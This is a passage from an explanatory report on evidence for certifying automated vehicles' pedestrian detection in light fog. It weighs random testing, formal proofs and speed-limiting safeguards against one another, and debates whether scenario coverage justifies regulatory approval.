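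| Proof over a range | Calculate a lower limit on the score that holds at every density in the range | Other streets, and effects missing from the fog formula |
| System-level safeguard | Make the car slow to 30 km/h whenever visibility is below 1 km | Fog that the car fails to recognise |

A smoothness measurement, which would show how often detections come and go as fog thickens, would take little compute here. On Li and colleagues' scale, light fog as defined in step 1 runs from about 0.05 to 0.17, and their grid has only one level in that range, at 0.125. Testing 25 levels, 0.005 apart, on all 7,481 of their images would take about 187,000 runs, a small fraction of the number in their full design.

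Random sampling supports step 4 most directly, because the sample varies the streets and pedestrians along with the fog. If the encounters take place on real roads, they also support step 5. But test drivers would have to seek out light fog and meet 3,000 pedestrians in it, and the count would restart after a significant change to the detector. A proof also covers the fog densities between those tested, but today's verifiers can handle only networks much smaller than the detectors in cars.

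The safeguard instead makes the claim easier to meet. At 30 kilometres an hour the car stops in 10 metres, so the detector has another 15 metres, or 1.8 seconds, to find the pedestrian. The extra time helps with brief misses, but not with a pedestrian whose score stays below the threshold throughout the approach. The safeguard also depends on a monitor that detects light fog, and the monitor that Becker and colleagues built was least reliable when the image was only mildly degraded.

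An assessor could reasonably accept a combination, such as a smoothness measurement on several hundred streets, a smaller random sample on real roads, and the lower speed. The evidence for each would still have to be about the same detector and use the same definition of light fog.

### Is coverage a sound basis for approval?

The argument for scenario coverage is largely practical, because authorities have to decide before a vehicle goes on sale, when they can't yet use distance driven to prove it safe. *Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020) presents the stronger claim that, with sufficient coverage of known scenarios, a system can be expected to react effectively in unknown ones too. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomed the UN rules because they set uniform performance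 requirements and tests.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, doubt that this reasoning applies to systems that learn. They write that traditional safety engineering assumes predictable behaviour, a well-defined environment and a human who can take over, and that certification also requires a complete specification in advance. In their main example, automatic emergency braking, a person would react too slowly to take over. They add that a network's behaviour is uncertain even after small changes to its input. On this view, passing many test scenarios can make a system seem safer than it is.

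Rueß and Burton's point about specification is stronger than their point about small changes in the input. Nobody can write down in advance what every pedestrian in fog looks like, so no list of scenarios can be complete. For small changes, they cite attacks that alter one pixel, which are weak evidence about fog. They also say that many of their own claims need further support. They would still use safety arguments, but with the uncertainty of each part stated.

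Balcombe's passage has the opposite weakness, because its meaning depends on how one reads "sufficient". The adaptive tests in rendered weather support the expectation for a detector's average performance, but much less for its detection of any one pedestrian. An authority that accepts coverage as evidence should therefore ask whether the manufacturer's claim is about average performance or about each pedestrian.

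Both sides have reason to want vehicles monitored after they go on sale. Neurohr and colleagues consider monitoring inevitable because roads and traffic keep changing, and the UN rules require it. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology. But monitoring records crashes more reliably than missed detections. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian in mist and the pedestrian steps back in time, the manufacturer may never learn of it.
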